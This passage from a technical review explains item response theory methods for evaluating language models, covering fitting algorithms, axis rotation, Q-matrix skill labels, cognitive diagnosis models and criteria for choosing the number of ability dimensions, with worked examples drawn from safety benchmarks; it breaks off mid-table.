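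Qu and colleagues made the search much faster for fits with one ability. Their method replaces the logistic likelihood with a sequence of least-squares problems. Suppose the fit currently predicts a 60% chance of success in some cell, which corresponds to aθ + d = 0.41. If the answer was right, the method sets a target of 0.41 + 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.01 for that cell. If it was wrong, the target is 0.41 − 4 × 0.6 = −1.99. The method then updates the discriminations, intercepts and abilities in turn to bring aθ + d closer to the targets, calculates new targets, and repeats. The targets are built so that the fit cannot get worse from one round to the next.

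On six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 2,211 language models, the new method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. The EM algorithm in mirt failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks. When the number of items increased 22-fold, from 541 to 12,032, the running time increased 104-fold for the new method and 392-fold for L-BFGS-B, the optimizer Krumdick and colleagues used.

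### Empty cells and richer responses

Few groups can afford to run every language model on every item. All three approaches can handle missing responses by summing the log-likelihood over only the observed cells, provided there is enough overlap. In its experiments, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) required at least two items per system and three systems per item. Even with a large matrix, if one group of language models answered only coding items and another answered only French items, the data could not be used to estimate how coding and French ability are correlated.

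Why a result is missing also matters. If developers publish only the results on which their language models did well, the fit will overestimate those language models' abilities, and adding more results selected this way will not correct the error.

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, provide a joint method for several abilities, with confidence intervals for the abilities and for the chance of success in unobserved cells. The method finds a rough starting point by matrix decomposition, refines it, and then runs ordinary gradient descent. Their proofs assume that every cell is equally likely to be observed, independently of the others. Leaderboards rarely meet that condition, because expensive language models and expensive benchmarks have more gaps.

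Another way to get more information from a small panel is to record the probability each language model gives the correct option, not just whether it answered correctly. One language model may give that option 95% and another only 40%, yet both score 1 if it is their first choice. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit a single 2PL model to these probabilities where they are available and to binary answers elsewhere. In their simulations, adding language models with probabilities improved the item parameter estimates more efficiently than adding ones with binary answers. Adding noisy binary answers to an already precise set of probabilities sometimes increased the error.

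The simulations assume that both kinds of response have the same expected value. This is doubtful when one language model picks an option immediately and another reasons at length first. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU data from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, they found systematic shifts in ability between the two evaluation procedures.

Repeated queries cannot replace additional language models. Asking the same 20 language models every question 50 times would reduce the noise in each model's score on each question, but the item parameter estimates would still depend on only 20 sets of abilities.

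### Scale, sign and rotation

Even unlimited data would leave some properties of a fit undetermined. Doubling every θ₁ and halving every a₁ leaves the product a₁θ₁ unchanged, so the responses can't determine the unit of ability. Adding 1 to every θ₁ and subtracting each item's a₁ from its intercept also leaves every prediction unchanged, so the responses can't determine the zero point. Reversing the sign of every θ₁ and every a₁ changes which end of the axis counts as "more able" but doesn't change any prediction.

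With two or more abilities, the axes can also rotate. The earlier example used arithmetic and French as its axes. The table describes the same three items and two language models in two other ways, keeping the intercepts at zero.

| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45° | Oblique axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 (calculation), a | (1.2, 0.2) | (0.99, −0.71) | (1.22, 0) |
| Item 2 (grammar), a | (0.2, 1.2) | (0.99, 0.71) | (0, 1.22) |
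| Item 3 (word problem), a | (0.8, 0.8) | (1.13, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| Language model A, θ | (1.5, 0) | (1.06, −1.06) | (1.48, 0.25) |
| Language model B, θ | (0, 1.5) | (1.06, 1.06) | (0.25, 1.48) |
| Correlation between abilities | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

For A on item 1, a·θ is 1.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8 on the original axes, 0.99 × 1.06 + 0.71 × 1.06 = 1.8 on the turned axes, and 1.22 × 1.48 = 1.8 on the oblique axes. The chance of success is 86% in all three cases, and the other cells also agree. In general, multiplying every ability vector by an invertible matrix H and every loading vector by the transposed inverse of H leaves a·θ unchanged.

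The interpretations, however, differ. The original axes describe two uncorrelated abilities, arithmetic and French. After the 45° turn, the axes describe one general ability, on which all three items load positively, and a second dimension that contrasts French with arithmetic. The oblique axes describe two positively correlated abilities. All three descriptions fit any set of right and wrong answers equally well, so whether an exploratory fit shows a general ability depends partly on where the analyst puts the axes.

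Analysts remove these freedoms by convention. A standard normal prior on each ability fixes the zero point and the unit. Qu and colleagues fix the sign by requiring non-negative discriminations. With several abilities, an analyst can flip any axis on which most loadings are negative. The prior does not fix the rotation, because a normal distribution with equal spreads and no correlation stays the same when the axes rotate.

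Fixing some loadings at zero determines the position of the axes. In the echelon pattern, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used, the first item may load only on the first ability, the second item only on the first two, and so on. In the example, this turns the axes by 9° and gives the items loadings of (1.22, 0), (0.39, 1.15) and (0.92, 0.66). The first ability is now whatever item 1 measures. The echelon pattern is enough for the computation but gives the axes no particular meaning. In a confirmatory fit, the zeros come from the Q-matrix instead, and if they are well placed, they fix the axes in a position that the analyst chose for a reason.

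After an exploratory fit, analysts usually rotate the axes again to find simple structure, where each item has large loadings on few abilities. Orthogonal methods such as varimax keep the abilities uncorrelated, while oblique methods such as oblimin allow correlations. Chen and Zhang call the requirement of uncorrelated abilities somewhat artificial, and it suits language models poorly because their abilities tend to rise together. A penalty on the loadings, like the one Krumdick and colleagues used, can favor simple structure during the fit itself. All these methods assume that most items depend on few abilities. If most items depend on several, as the French word problem does, the axes with the simplest structure may not correspond to the real abilities.

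### How many parameters a fit has

An exploratory fit with J items and D abilities has D loadings and one intercept per item, or J(D + 1) numbers in total. Not all of them are free, because the axes can rotate. The echelon pattern makes the excess easy to count. It sets D − 1 loadings of the first item to zero, D − 2 of the second, and so on down to none for item D. The zeros add up to D(D − 1)/2, so the number of free item parameters is:

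J(D + 1) − D(D − 1)/2

The abilities don't appear in this count, because marginal maximum likelihood averages over them. For the 5,055 prompts in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the formula gives:

| Abilities | Free item parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,110 |
| 2 | 15,164 |
| 3 | 20,217 |
| 4 | 25,269 |

The AIC values published for these fits imply the same counts. The rotation correction is at most six parameters here, so adding an ability mainly means adding one loading for every item. With four abilities, nearly every item has five parameters, and the only direct evidence about them is a column of 134 zeros and ones.

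### Runaway discriminations

When only a few models have answered an item, its estimated discrimination can be infinite. Suppose four language models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the two stronger ones solve an item. With the difficulty at 0, the probability of this pattern is 26% if the discrimination is 1, 85% if it is 5, and 99.99% if it is 20. Every increase improves the fit, so no finite value is best.

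Perfect separation of an item's right and wrong answers is more likely when the item response model includes more abilities. Four language models can produce 16 patterns of right and wrong answers to an item. If the language models lie on a single axis, one cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones in 8 of these patterns, including the two where all the answers are the same. If they are spread over a plane, with no three in a line, a straight line can do so in 14.

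Items that every language model passes cause a similar problem, because raising the intercept can always improve the fit. For items that every language model fails, lowering it does the same. Analysts therefore drop both kinds before fitting. Krumdick and colleagues repeat this for each training set, then predict that new language models will get the same result on the dropped items as the old ones did. This rule works well until a language model is strong enough to solve an item that every earlier one failed. Such an item might be very informative about new language models, but it has no fitted parameters.

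Even when all the estimates are finite, they can be far off. Suppose the language models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution and the analyst knows them exactly. For an item with a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the standard error of the estimated discrimination is then about 0.53 with 25 models, 0.23 with 134 and 0.08 with 1,000. If all 5,055 items had a true discrimination of exactly 1, the highest estimate from 134 models would still be around 1.8 by chance. Picking the items with the highest estimates therefore means picking many whose discrimination is overestimated.

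*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* showed this effect in real data with a split-half test, in which the top 25 items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A log-normal prior on the discriminations and a normal prior on the intercepts raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

A higher percentage does not prove that a prior is better, because a prior strong enough to make all discriminations equal would score 100% and remove every real difference between items. These priors left most estimates about where they were and mainly pulled in the extreme ones, as a useful prior should. But the items with the highest estimates lost between a quarter and a third of their apparent discrimination.

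More complicated formulas made the instability worse. Without priors on the discriminations, the 2PL and the fits with guessing parameters reached the iteration limit for most of the eight benchmarks. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter version had a lower likelihood than the three-parameter version. The four-parameter formula contains the three-parameter one as a special case, so its likelihood cannot be lower at the true optimum, and the algorithm had therefore failed to find the best solution. Priors on the loadings serve to stabilize fits with several abilities, for which this analysis used a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.5.

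### Scoring a new language model

Once the item parameters have been estimated, the analyst can add a new language model by keeping them fixed, collecting the language model's answers to some of the items, and estimating only its abilities. As Maia Polo and colleagues point out, this is a logistic regression in which the loadings are the predictors, the intercepts are known constants, and the abilities are the coefficients. The estimated abilities are on the same scale even when the language models answered different items.

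With few answers, the ability estimates can diverge, just as discriminations can. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* prevents this with a standard normal prior and reports the most probable ability given the prior and the answers. Suppose a new language model solves the calculation and the French word problem from the example but fails the grammar question. Its most probable abilities are 0.63 in arithmetic and −0.18 in French. If it had solved all three, they would be 0.63 in both. Without the prior, the estimates would not be finite in either case.

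Krumdick and colleagues use a more informative prior, based on the average abilities of the language models already fitted and the correlations between those abilities. If arithmetic and French ability usually go together, a few correct arithmetic answers will also raise a model's estimated French ability. This helps when a new model resembles the earlier ones, but for a specialist the prior will understate the difference that the second ability was meant to capture, until there are enough answers to outweigh it.

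Holding the item parameters fixed also treats them as exact. The usual standard errors for a new language model then reflect its limited number of answers but not the error in the item parameters, which may be large if the original panel was small. The parameters can go out of date too, since they describe how older language models responded. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend periodically re-estimating the parameters with data from newer models.

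## Abilities defined before the fit

Many researchers decide which abilities exist and which items require them before the fit, then estimate how much of each ability every language model has. The simplest version of this approach treats each benchmark as one ability, and more detailed versions label every item separately. In an exploratory fit, by contrast, the analyst names the dimensions afterwards, and the responses do not determine the axes.

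### One ability per benchmark

For an item in benchmark t, the formula is:

P(correct) = σ(aθ_t + d)

Here θ_t is the language model's ability on that benchmark. This is a MIRT model with one dimension per benchmark and a single non-zero loading per item. The abilities can correlate, and usually do.

Because no item depends on two of these abilities, an analyst can fit an ordinary 2PL to each benchmark separately. This gives a table with one row per language model and one estimated ability per benchmark. A factor analysis of the table then looks for a smaller number of abilities that explain why the columns correlate. With one common factor g, this second stage assumes that θ_t = w_t g + u_t, where w_t is the benchmark's weight on the common factor and u_t is the part specific to the benchmark. Substituting this into the first formula gives:

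P(correct) = σ(a w_t g + a u_t + d)

The two-stage procedure therefore amounts to a bifactor model in which the ratio between an item's two loadings is the same for every item in the benchmark. An ordinary bifactor model lets this ratio vary from item to item. If w_t is 0.8, an item with a discrimination of 1 has loadings of 0.8 and 1, and an item with a discrimination of 1.5 has loadings of 1.2 and 1.5.

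The method depends on the assumption that no item draws on two benchmark abilities. This assumption fails when a benchmark's items mix, say, arithmetic and French in different proportions. Suppose half the items are the calculation from the earlier example and half are the French word problem. Language model A beats B on the calculations (86% against 57%) and ties on the word problems, but a single benchmark ability that puts A ahead predicts that A leads on both. The factor analysis cannot correct this because it receives only one number for each language model on each benchmark.

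Errors from the first stage also carry over into the second. If two benchmark abilities have a true correlation of 0.9, but 20% of the variance in each set of estimates is error, the estimates will correlate at about 0.72. Short benchmarks give noisier estimates, so the abilities they measure can look more distinct than they are.

### Sharing information between benchmarks

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the domain abilities together. It defines a general ability as the one closest on average to the domain abilities, then adds a penalty for each domain ability's distance from it. The distance is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation across language models between the domain ability and the general one. The penalty can range from zero, which is equivalent to fitting each domain separately, to infinity, which gives every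 domain the same ability.

Fitting each domain separately uses only that domain's items, so the estimates are noisy when the domain is small. A one-ability fit uses all the items but cannot represent differences between domains. Xie and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the error of their method shrinks at the better of these two approaches' rates. In simulations with 100 language models and 18 domains of 50 to 100 items, their method estimated the domain abilities much more accurately than separate fits did. Those simulations assumed that every domain ability correlated at 0.87 or more with a common ability, which favors methods that share information across domains.

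They then applied the method to 4,272 language models and 13,232 MMLU items from 56 subjects, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. The table shows some of their distances converted into correlations.

| Subject | Correlation with general ability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High school mathematics | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.83 | 0.90 |
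| Global facts | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The median subject's ability had a correlation of 0.99 with the general ability, partly because the penalty can make the two identical. College mathematics and abstract algebra lie at opposite ends of the second principal component of the subject abilities, so the subjects with lower correlations do not form a single mathematical ability.

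Forcing all subjects to share one ability moved 271 language models down the ranking by more than 1,000 places. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence of real differences between subjects, but they set aside the possibility of contamination. Of their top 20 models, 17 belong to a single series whose results had already been questioned in a leaderboard discussion. If those models had seen the test questions during training, their subject abilities would partly measure memorization.

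Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced LEGO-IRT in *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models*. It shares information differently, by giving each language model a general ability plus an offset for each benchmark and estimating how the offsets correlate. It can also give each scoring metric its own offset in the same way. For metrics between 0 and 1, such as BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, LEGO-IRT replaces the 2PL with a normal distribution for the log-odds of the score.

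Liao and colleagues tested 70 language models on five benchmarks. On the three with right-or-wrong answers (MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the Chinese exam C-Eval), the joint fit predicted held-out responses better than standard IRT and the tinyBenchmarks method. On summarization and translation, using seven metrics together improved predictions of BLEU. They report that such structural information cut estimation error by up to 10%.

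The offsets for MMLU and C-Eval are almost uncorrelated, and Liao and colleagues conclude that performance in one language does not directly translate to the other. This interpretation is less secure, because the offsets measure only what remains after removing the general ability, which the two benchmarks share. Accuracies on the three benchmarks correlate above 0.7.

Even the sign of a correlation between offsets can depend on the priors. Suppose two benchmark abilities each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.2. Removing a general ability with a variance of 1 leaves offsets with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.20. Multiplying every discrimination by 1.118 and dividing every ability by the same number leaves all predictions unchanged, but it reduces the variances to 1.6 and the covariance to 0.96. Removing a general ability with a variance of 1 then leaves offsets with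 a correlation of −0.07.

### The Q-matrix

A Q-matrix allows an item to require several abilities. It has a row for each item, a column for each ability, and a 1 wherever the analyst thinks the item requires the ability. For the three items from the earlier example, it might be:

| | Arithmetic | French |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 (calculation) | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 (grammar) | 0 | 1 |
| Item 3 (word problem in French) | 1 | 1 |

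In a compensatory fit, each 0 fixes a loading at zero, while each 1 leaves the loading to be estimated from the responses:

- Item 1: P(correct) = σ(a₁₁θ₁ + d₁)
- Item 2: P(correct) = σ(a₂₂θ₂ + d₂)
- Item 3: P(correct) = σ(a₃₁θ₁ + a₃₂θ₂ + d₃)

If the second item, the grammar question, has an estimated loading of 1.2 and an intercept of zero, a language model with abilities (1.5, 0) has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, because arithmetic ability no longer affects the probability.

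The labels can be slightly wrong without making the fit any worse. In the original example, the calculation had a small loading on French and the grammar question had a small loading on arithmetic, but the Q-matrix sets both to zero. The oblique axes in the previous section have this pattern of zeros and reproduce every original prediction. The first column is still called arithmetic, but it now measures the combination of arithmetic and a little French that the calculation requires.

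With two correlated abilities, the first two well-placed zeros only set the axes. Any further zero is a testable restriction on the fit. Suppose the analyst adds a second calculation, with no French, and labels it arithmetic only. The fit must then treat both calculations as measuring exactly the same ability, although the first needs some French. An exploratory fit with two abilities doesn't have this restriction, so it can reveal the mistake if there are enough responses.

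### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, built a much larger Q-matrix for 2,599 items from three mathematics benchmarks. A language model first listed the knowledge and reasoning that each item required. It then arranged these into a hierarchy based on school and university curricula and on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. Experts reviewed the whole hierarchy and reduced 45 candidate abilities to 35. Of these, 22 concern knowledge, such as polynomials, and 13 concern reasoning, such as error diagnosis. A language model then assigned abilities from this list to each item. Experts checked a random 10% of the results from the first and last steps.

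The fit uses a neural model related to MIRT. For each ability an item requires, it subtracts the item's difficulty on that ability from the language model's ability and multiplies the difference by the item's discrimination. A small neural network combines these products into a predicted probability of success. The network's weights cannot be negative, so a higher ability never lowers that probability.

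Zhang and colleagues tested 41 language models and scored their predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On items left out of the fit, the average AUC for each language model was between 0.80 and 0.89 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.86 when predicting one benchmark from another. A one-ability IRT model and a prediction based on overall accuracy both scored 0.50.

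Those baselines' scores were inevitable because Zhang and colleagues give every unseen item the same difficulty and discrimination, so a one-ability fit predicts the same chance of success for a given language model on all of them. The 35-ability fit can still make different predictions for items with different labels, and labels also carry information about difficulty. If every language model does worse on calculus than on arithmetic, the labels will help to predict answers even if no language model is unusually good or bad at calculus. A fairer baseline would combine one ability with an average difficulty for each label.

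The other results have a similar weakness. For 14 of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, language model rankings correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. A general ability would produce the same agreement, because strong language models would rank high on everything. Evidence for separate abilities would need to show, for example, that algebra scores on one benchmark predict algebra scores on another better than geometry scores on the first benchmark do.

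The labels also cover the abilities very unevenly. "Synthesis and evaluation" applies to 59% to 66% of the items in each benchmark. "Procedure execution", defined as carrying out algorithms or computational steps accurately, applies to none, which is implausible for 2,599 mathematics problems. The responses therefore contain no information about that ability. The chemistry version has more abilities (58) than language models, so some of its columns must be combinations of others.

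### Abilities that are either mastered or missing

Cognitive diagnosis models usually replace the continuous ability with a yes-or-no one, often called an attribute or skill. The classic example is DINA, which stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". A language model is ready for an item only if it has mastered every skill that the Q-matrix lists for it. The probability of a correct answer is then:

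- 1 − s if it has mastered all the required skills
- g if it lacks at least one of them

Here s is the item's slipping probability, the chance of failing despite having the skills, and g is its guessing probability. With s = 0.2 and g = 0.1 for all three items in the example, the predictions are:

| Skills mastered | Calculation | Grammar | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |
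| Arithmetic only | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| French only | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

This is an extreme noncompensatory rule, because mastering one of two required skills doesn't help at all.

K skills give 2^K possible profiles, or about 268 million for 28 skills, so averaging over all of them is impractical. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) avoid this by repeatedly drawing one plausible value for each skill of each language model and each entry of the Q-matrix, then updating the guessing and slipping probabilities. They applied the method to 2,765 language models and 903 hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

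They built an initial Q-matrix by grouping the problems into 28 clusters, based on how similar the text of their questions and solutions was, and treating each cluster as one skill. The fit gives each entry a 90% prior probability of being correct, then revises it using the responses. This prior is weak, equivalent to about 2.2 units of log-likelihood, compared with the evidence from 2,765 responses per item.

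Some labels stayed the same, such as "complex numbers" for a problem about powers of i. A problem about the smallest distance from the origin to a parabola began with "range of functions" and gained "solve equations". Another, about two quadratic equations with a common root, lost "complex numbers" and gained both "range of functions" and "solve equations". Liu and colleagues explain that solving it takes algebraic manipulation but no explicit calculation with complex numbers.

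Such explanations are plausible, but difficulty could also cause these changes. Suppose language models differ on only one scale, and skill 1 is "mastered" above −0.5 and skill 2 above 0.5. The two skills are two cut-offs on the same scale, so a harder item will fit better under skill 2 whatever its content. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between average mastery and plain accuracy. This supports the overall level of the estimates, but an average over 28 skills cannot show whether the skills differ from one another. The fit also leaves much unexplained, since language models with all the skills an item requires still miss it about half the time.

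SkillEval, by Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), is larger in scale, with 3,811 language models, 9,523 items from five benchmarks and 100 skills. GPT-4o-mini described the skills each item requires, and a clustering algorithm merged the resulting 13,276 different phrases into the 100 skills. A language model's mastery of a skill can take any value between 0 and 1, and the formula is nearly the same as in the 35-ability framework. A text encoder supplies each item's difficulty and discrimination, so the method can make predictions for new items.

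Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 skill-question pairs. For 83.6% of the pairs, a majority judged that the question required the skill.

### Testing the labels

The annotators judge only the questions. Algebra and geometry questions require different knowledge, but if every language model that is good at one is equally good at the other, the responses show only one ability, even if the annotators named two.

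Arda and colleagues argue that exploratory multidimensional fits are worse because they are hard to interpret and change from run to run. They fitted both kinds of model repeatedly from different random starting points. The average correlation between matching dimensions in different runs was 0.96 for SkillEval and about 0 for IRTNet, a neural version of MIRT. Rotation explains some of that difference, but rotating the IRTNet runs to match as closely as possible raised the correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43.

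IRTNet had between 232 and 1,024 dimensions in these tests, and the correlation was lowest with the most dimensions. If the responses determine only a handful of dimensions, the rest will be mostly noise and will lower the average correlation. The result is a good reason not to interpret hundreds of unlabeled dimensions, but it is weak evidence about an exploratory fit with two or five.

Stable estimates are also weak evidence that the labels are correct. If someone shuffled the 100 skill names among the items and kept the new assignment fixed, each "skill" with enough items would still produce similar estimates in every run, because it would measure overall ability on an arbitrary set of questions.

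Predictions are more informative, and SkillEval's offer limited support for 100 separate skills. On unseen items, IRTNet reached an AUC of 0.75 and SkillEval 0.72. On items included in the fit, an ordinary 2PL did best, with 0.86 against 0.82 for the other two models, although it had the advantage of separate parameters for every item. SkillEval's AUC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721 as the number of skills varied from 50 to 500.

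Arda and colleagues tested the profiles on 200 language models left out of the fit. When they gave every language model the same average profile, they predicted answers to unseen items with an AUC of 0.68. Estimating a separate profile for each from all 7,618 available answers raised this to only 0.69, so nearly all of the predictive success came from knowing which items are hard. Individual profiles were more useful for predicting benchmark scores, where they reduced the average error from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points, but a single ability for each language model might have achieved much of that reduction.

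A routing test, which sends each question to the language model most likely to solve it, gives better evidence for some separate abilities. The models SkillEval chose answered 65.7% of questions correctly, compared with 61.6% for the model with the best overall accuracy and 61.1% for the one with the highest 2PL ability. The latter two models have different strengths, and using whichever did better on each benchmark would have given about 64.1%. That figure benefits from hindsight because it uses the test results to choose between the models, but it suggests that five benchmark labels could provide much of the gain attributed to 100 skills.

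Arda and colleagues also compared 81 language models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had received extra training in following requests. Fourteen skills differed significantly. Eleven, mostly skills in following instructions, were higher after tuning, and three were slightly lower. A single ability could not produce that pattern, because it would move all the skills in the same direction. The result supports distinguishing instruction following from other abilities, but not distinguishing all 100 skills from one another.

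An exploratory fit can test the remaining distinctions, provided it has few enough dimensions to be stable. If the labels describe real differences between language models, items with the same label should point in more similar directions than items with different labels. An exploratory fit can also find a dimension that nobody thought to label. For example, a Q-matrix based on the content of the questions would never include the two Mistral variants' leaning towards the letter C as a separate ability.

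## Choosing the number of dimensions from the data

In an exploratory analysis, the analyst has to set the number of abilities, D, before fitting the model, and usually tries several values and compares the results. Adding an ability never makes the best possible fit worse, even on random data, because a model with three abilities reduces to one with two when every item's third loading is zero. Analysts therefore need a rule for deciding when an improvement in fit is too large to be chance.

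*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies most of the common rules to the same set of safety benchmarks. Depending on the rule, the estimated number of abilities ranges from two to 22.

### Scree plots and parallel analysis

The oldest rules use only the correlations between columns. Suppose a group of language models takes two arithmetic tests and two French tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.6, and tests of different subjects at 0.2. If each test has a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix divide this total among uncorrelated combinations of the tests. The average of all four tests has an eigenvalue of 2.0, the contrast between arithmetic and French has 1.2, and the difference between the two tests in each subject has 0.4.

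A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst looks for the "elbow" where the curve levels off and keeps the dimensions before it. In this example, the drop from 1.2 to 0.4 suggests keeping two dimensions. Real curves often bend gradually, so two analysts may see the elbow in different places.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the real table's eigenvalues with those of many random tables of the same size, instead of looking for an elbow. Unrelated columns still correlate slightly by chance, so the largest eigenvalue in a random table is above 1. If the cutoffs from the random tables were 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the analyst would keep the first two dimensions in the example, because 2.0 and 1.2 exceed their cutoffs and 0.4 doesn't.

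Horn used the average random eigenvalue as the cutoff. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the stricter practice of using the 95th percentile. Instead of drawing random numbers, the analyst can shuffle each column of the real table separately, as *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) explains. This preserves each item's success rate but removes the correlations between items.

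Parallel analysis has a good record in simulations, but when it is wrong, it more often keeps too many dimensions than too few. In one comparison that *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites, about 65% of its errors were overestimates. Its results can also be borderline. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found five factors in a table of benchmark scores. When the study adjusted for the language models' parameter counts, a sixth eigenvalue was marginally above its random counterpart, but the study used five factors throughout.

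### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* began with 192 language models and 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks. Each model answered each prompt once, at zero temperature. Responses on every benchmark were available for 169 models, and 134 of those also had a valid score for every prompt the researchers kept. The analysis of dimensions used only these 134.

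The main analysis follows the two-stage method described earlier, which fits a 2PL to each benchmark and then runs a factor analysis on the 134 language models' eight abilities. Parallel analysis kept two dimensions when it used principal components, which describe all the variance in each benchmark's abilities, and three when it used only the variance that each benchmark shares with the others.

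The study chose three dimensions, on the grounds that the first version tends to keep too few. Others would keep the lower number. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) reports that the classical methods are usually much better at counting principal components than at counting factors, and that some researchers recommend starting from the components even when they want factors.

The next two criteria measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. *Measuring Model Fit* (Kenny, 2024) notes that people disagree considerably about how close the match must be. Both criteria use χ², which measures the mismatch, and the degrees of freedom (df), the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters. If the factor model is correct, χ² should roughly equal df, so the excess, χ² − df, indicates real misfit.

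The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the excess over the degrees of freedom and the N language models:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the excess with that of a baseline in which all the benchmarks are uncorrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

A negative excess counts as zero in both. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 indicates a close fit, and a CFI above 0.95 indicates an acceptable fit.

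The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, so it supports three factors. The RMSEA was 0.32 with one factor and improved with each added factor, but never reached the conventional threshold.

The two criteria can disagree in this way because eight benchmarks have only 28 correlations. Fitting three factors uses 21 of them and leaves seven degrees of freedom. Suppose the baseline had an excess of 600 and the three-factor solution an excess of 18. The CFI would be 0.97, but the RMSEA would be √(18 / (7 × 133)) = 0.14. With so few degrees of freedom, RMSEA is often too high even for correct models, so a high value here is only weak evidence against three factors.

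One factor explains 47% of the variance in the eight benchmark-level abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. Each benchmark accounts for 12.5% of the total variance, so the third factor, which adds about 8 percentage points, contributes less than one benchmark's worth. These percentages apply only to the benchmark-level abilities, but an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* loosely describes the 77% as variation "across all the items", which would be a much stronger result.

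| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

The first factor has two ends because the benchmarks reward opposite behavior. A language model scores 1 on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench items by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard items by answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses anything that looks harmful will do well on the first two benchmarks and badly on the third, and a model that answers nearly everything will show the reverse. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard ability lie between −0.77 and −0.67.

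A single dimension can represent this trade-off if its loadings may be negative. When the researchers fitted one ability directly to all the prompts, the loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. An analyst who required positive discriminations, as is usual for the 2PL, would have to reverse the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard or add a dimension, so the number of abilities can depend on a scoring convention. The trade-off is incomplete, since the correlations are not close to −1, and some language models may be better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

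The other two factors are less secure because each rests on a pair of benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so its pairing with TruthfulQA is odd. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the set that score answers by searching for specific strings, and the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect that method. The researchers chose the factor names from which benchmarks grouped together, and they describe the names as summaries of the loadings, not validated concepts.

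### AIC and BIC for individual prompts

The two-stage method assumes that no prompt draws on two benchmark abilities. To check this, the researchers also fitted exploratory MIRT models with one to four abilities directly to the results of 134 language models on 5,055 prompts.

Parallel analysis is of little use for a matrix of this shape. The researchers shuffled the columns to set the cutoffs, and up to 22 components exceeded them, which they treat as an upper bound. With 134 rows, the correlation matrix has at most 133 eigenvalues above zero, and they add up to 5,055. In random data of this size, the largest eigenvalue would be around 51. A component can therefore pass with about 1% of the variance, which a small cluster of similar prompts might account for. The scree plot shows two dominant components and a visible third step.

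Binary scores can create extra components too. Suppose half the language models pass an easy item, a tenth pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. One ability explains both items perfectly, yet their correlation is only 0.33, because most models that pass the easy item fail the hard one. Items of similar difficulty correlate more strongly, so difficulty can look like a separate dimension. Chen and Li (2020) give the general reason in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*. The logistic function is curved, so even when a few abilities determine every value of a·θ + d, the resulting probabilities do not have an equally simple structure.

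Information criteria avoid this problem by working with the likelihood of the MIRT fit. With k free parameters, n observations and a log-likelihood of log L, the two most common are:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 log L

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. AIC estimates how well a fit would predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates how probable each fit is given the data, and it penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when n is above seven.

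For two abilities, k is 15,164 and log L is −248,299, so AIC is 30,328 + 496,598 = 526,926. With n = 134, ln(n) is 4.898, so BIC is 74,271 + 496,598 = 570,869. The same calculation reproduces the other published values to within two points, with the differences due to rounding. The last column below, which is not in the study, shows BIC recalculated with n set to the 677,370 individual responses instead of the 134 language models.

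| Abilities | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC, n = 134 | BIC, n = 677,370 (recalculated) |
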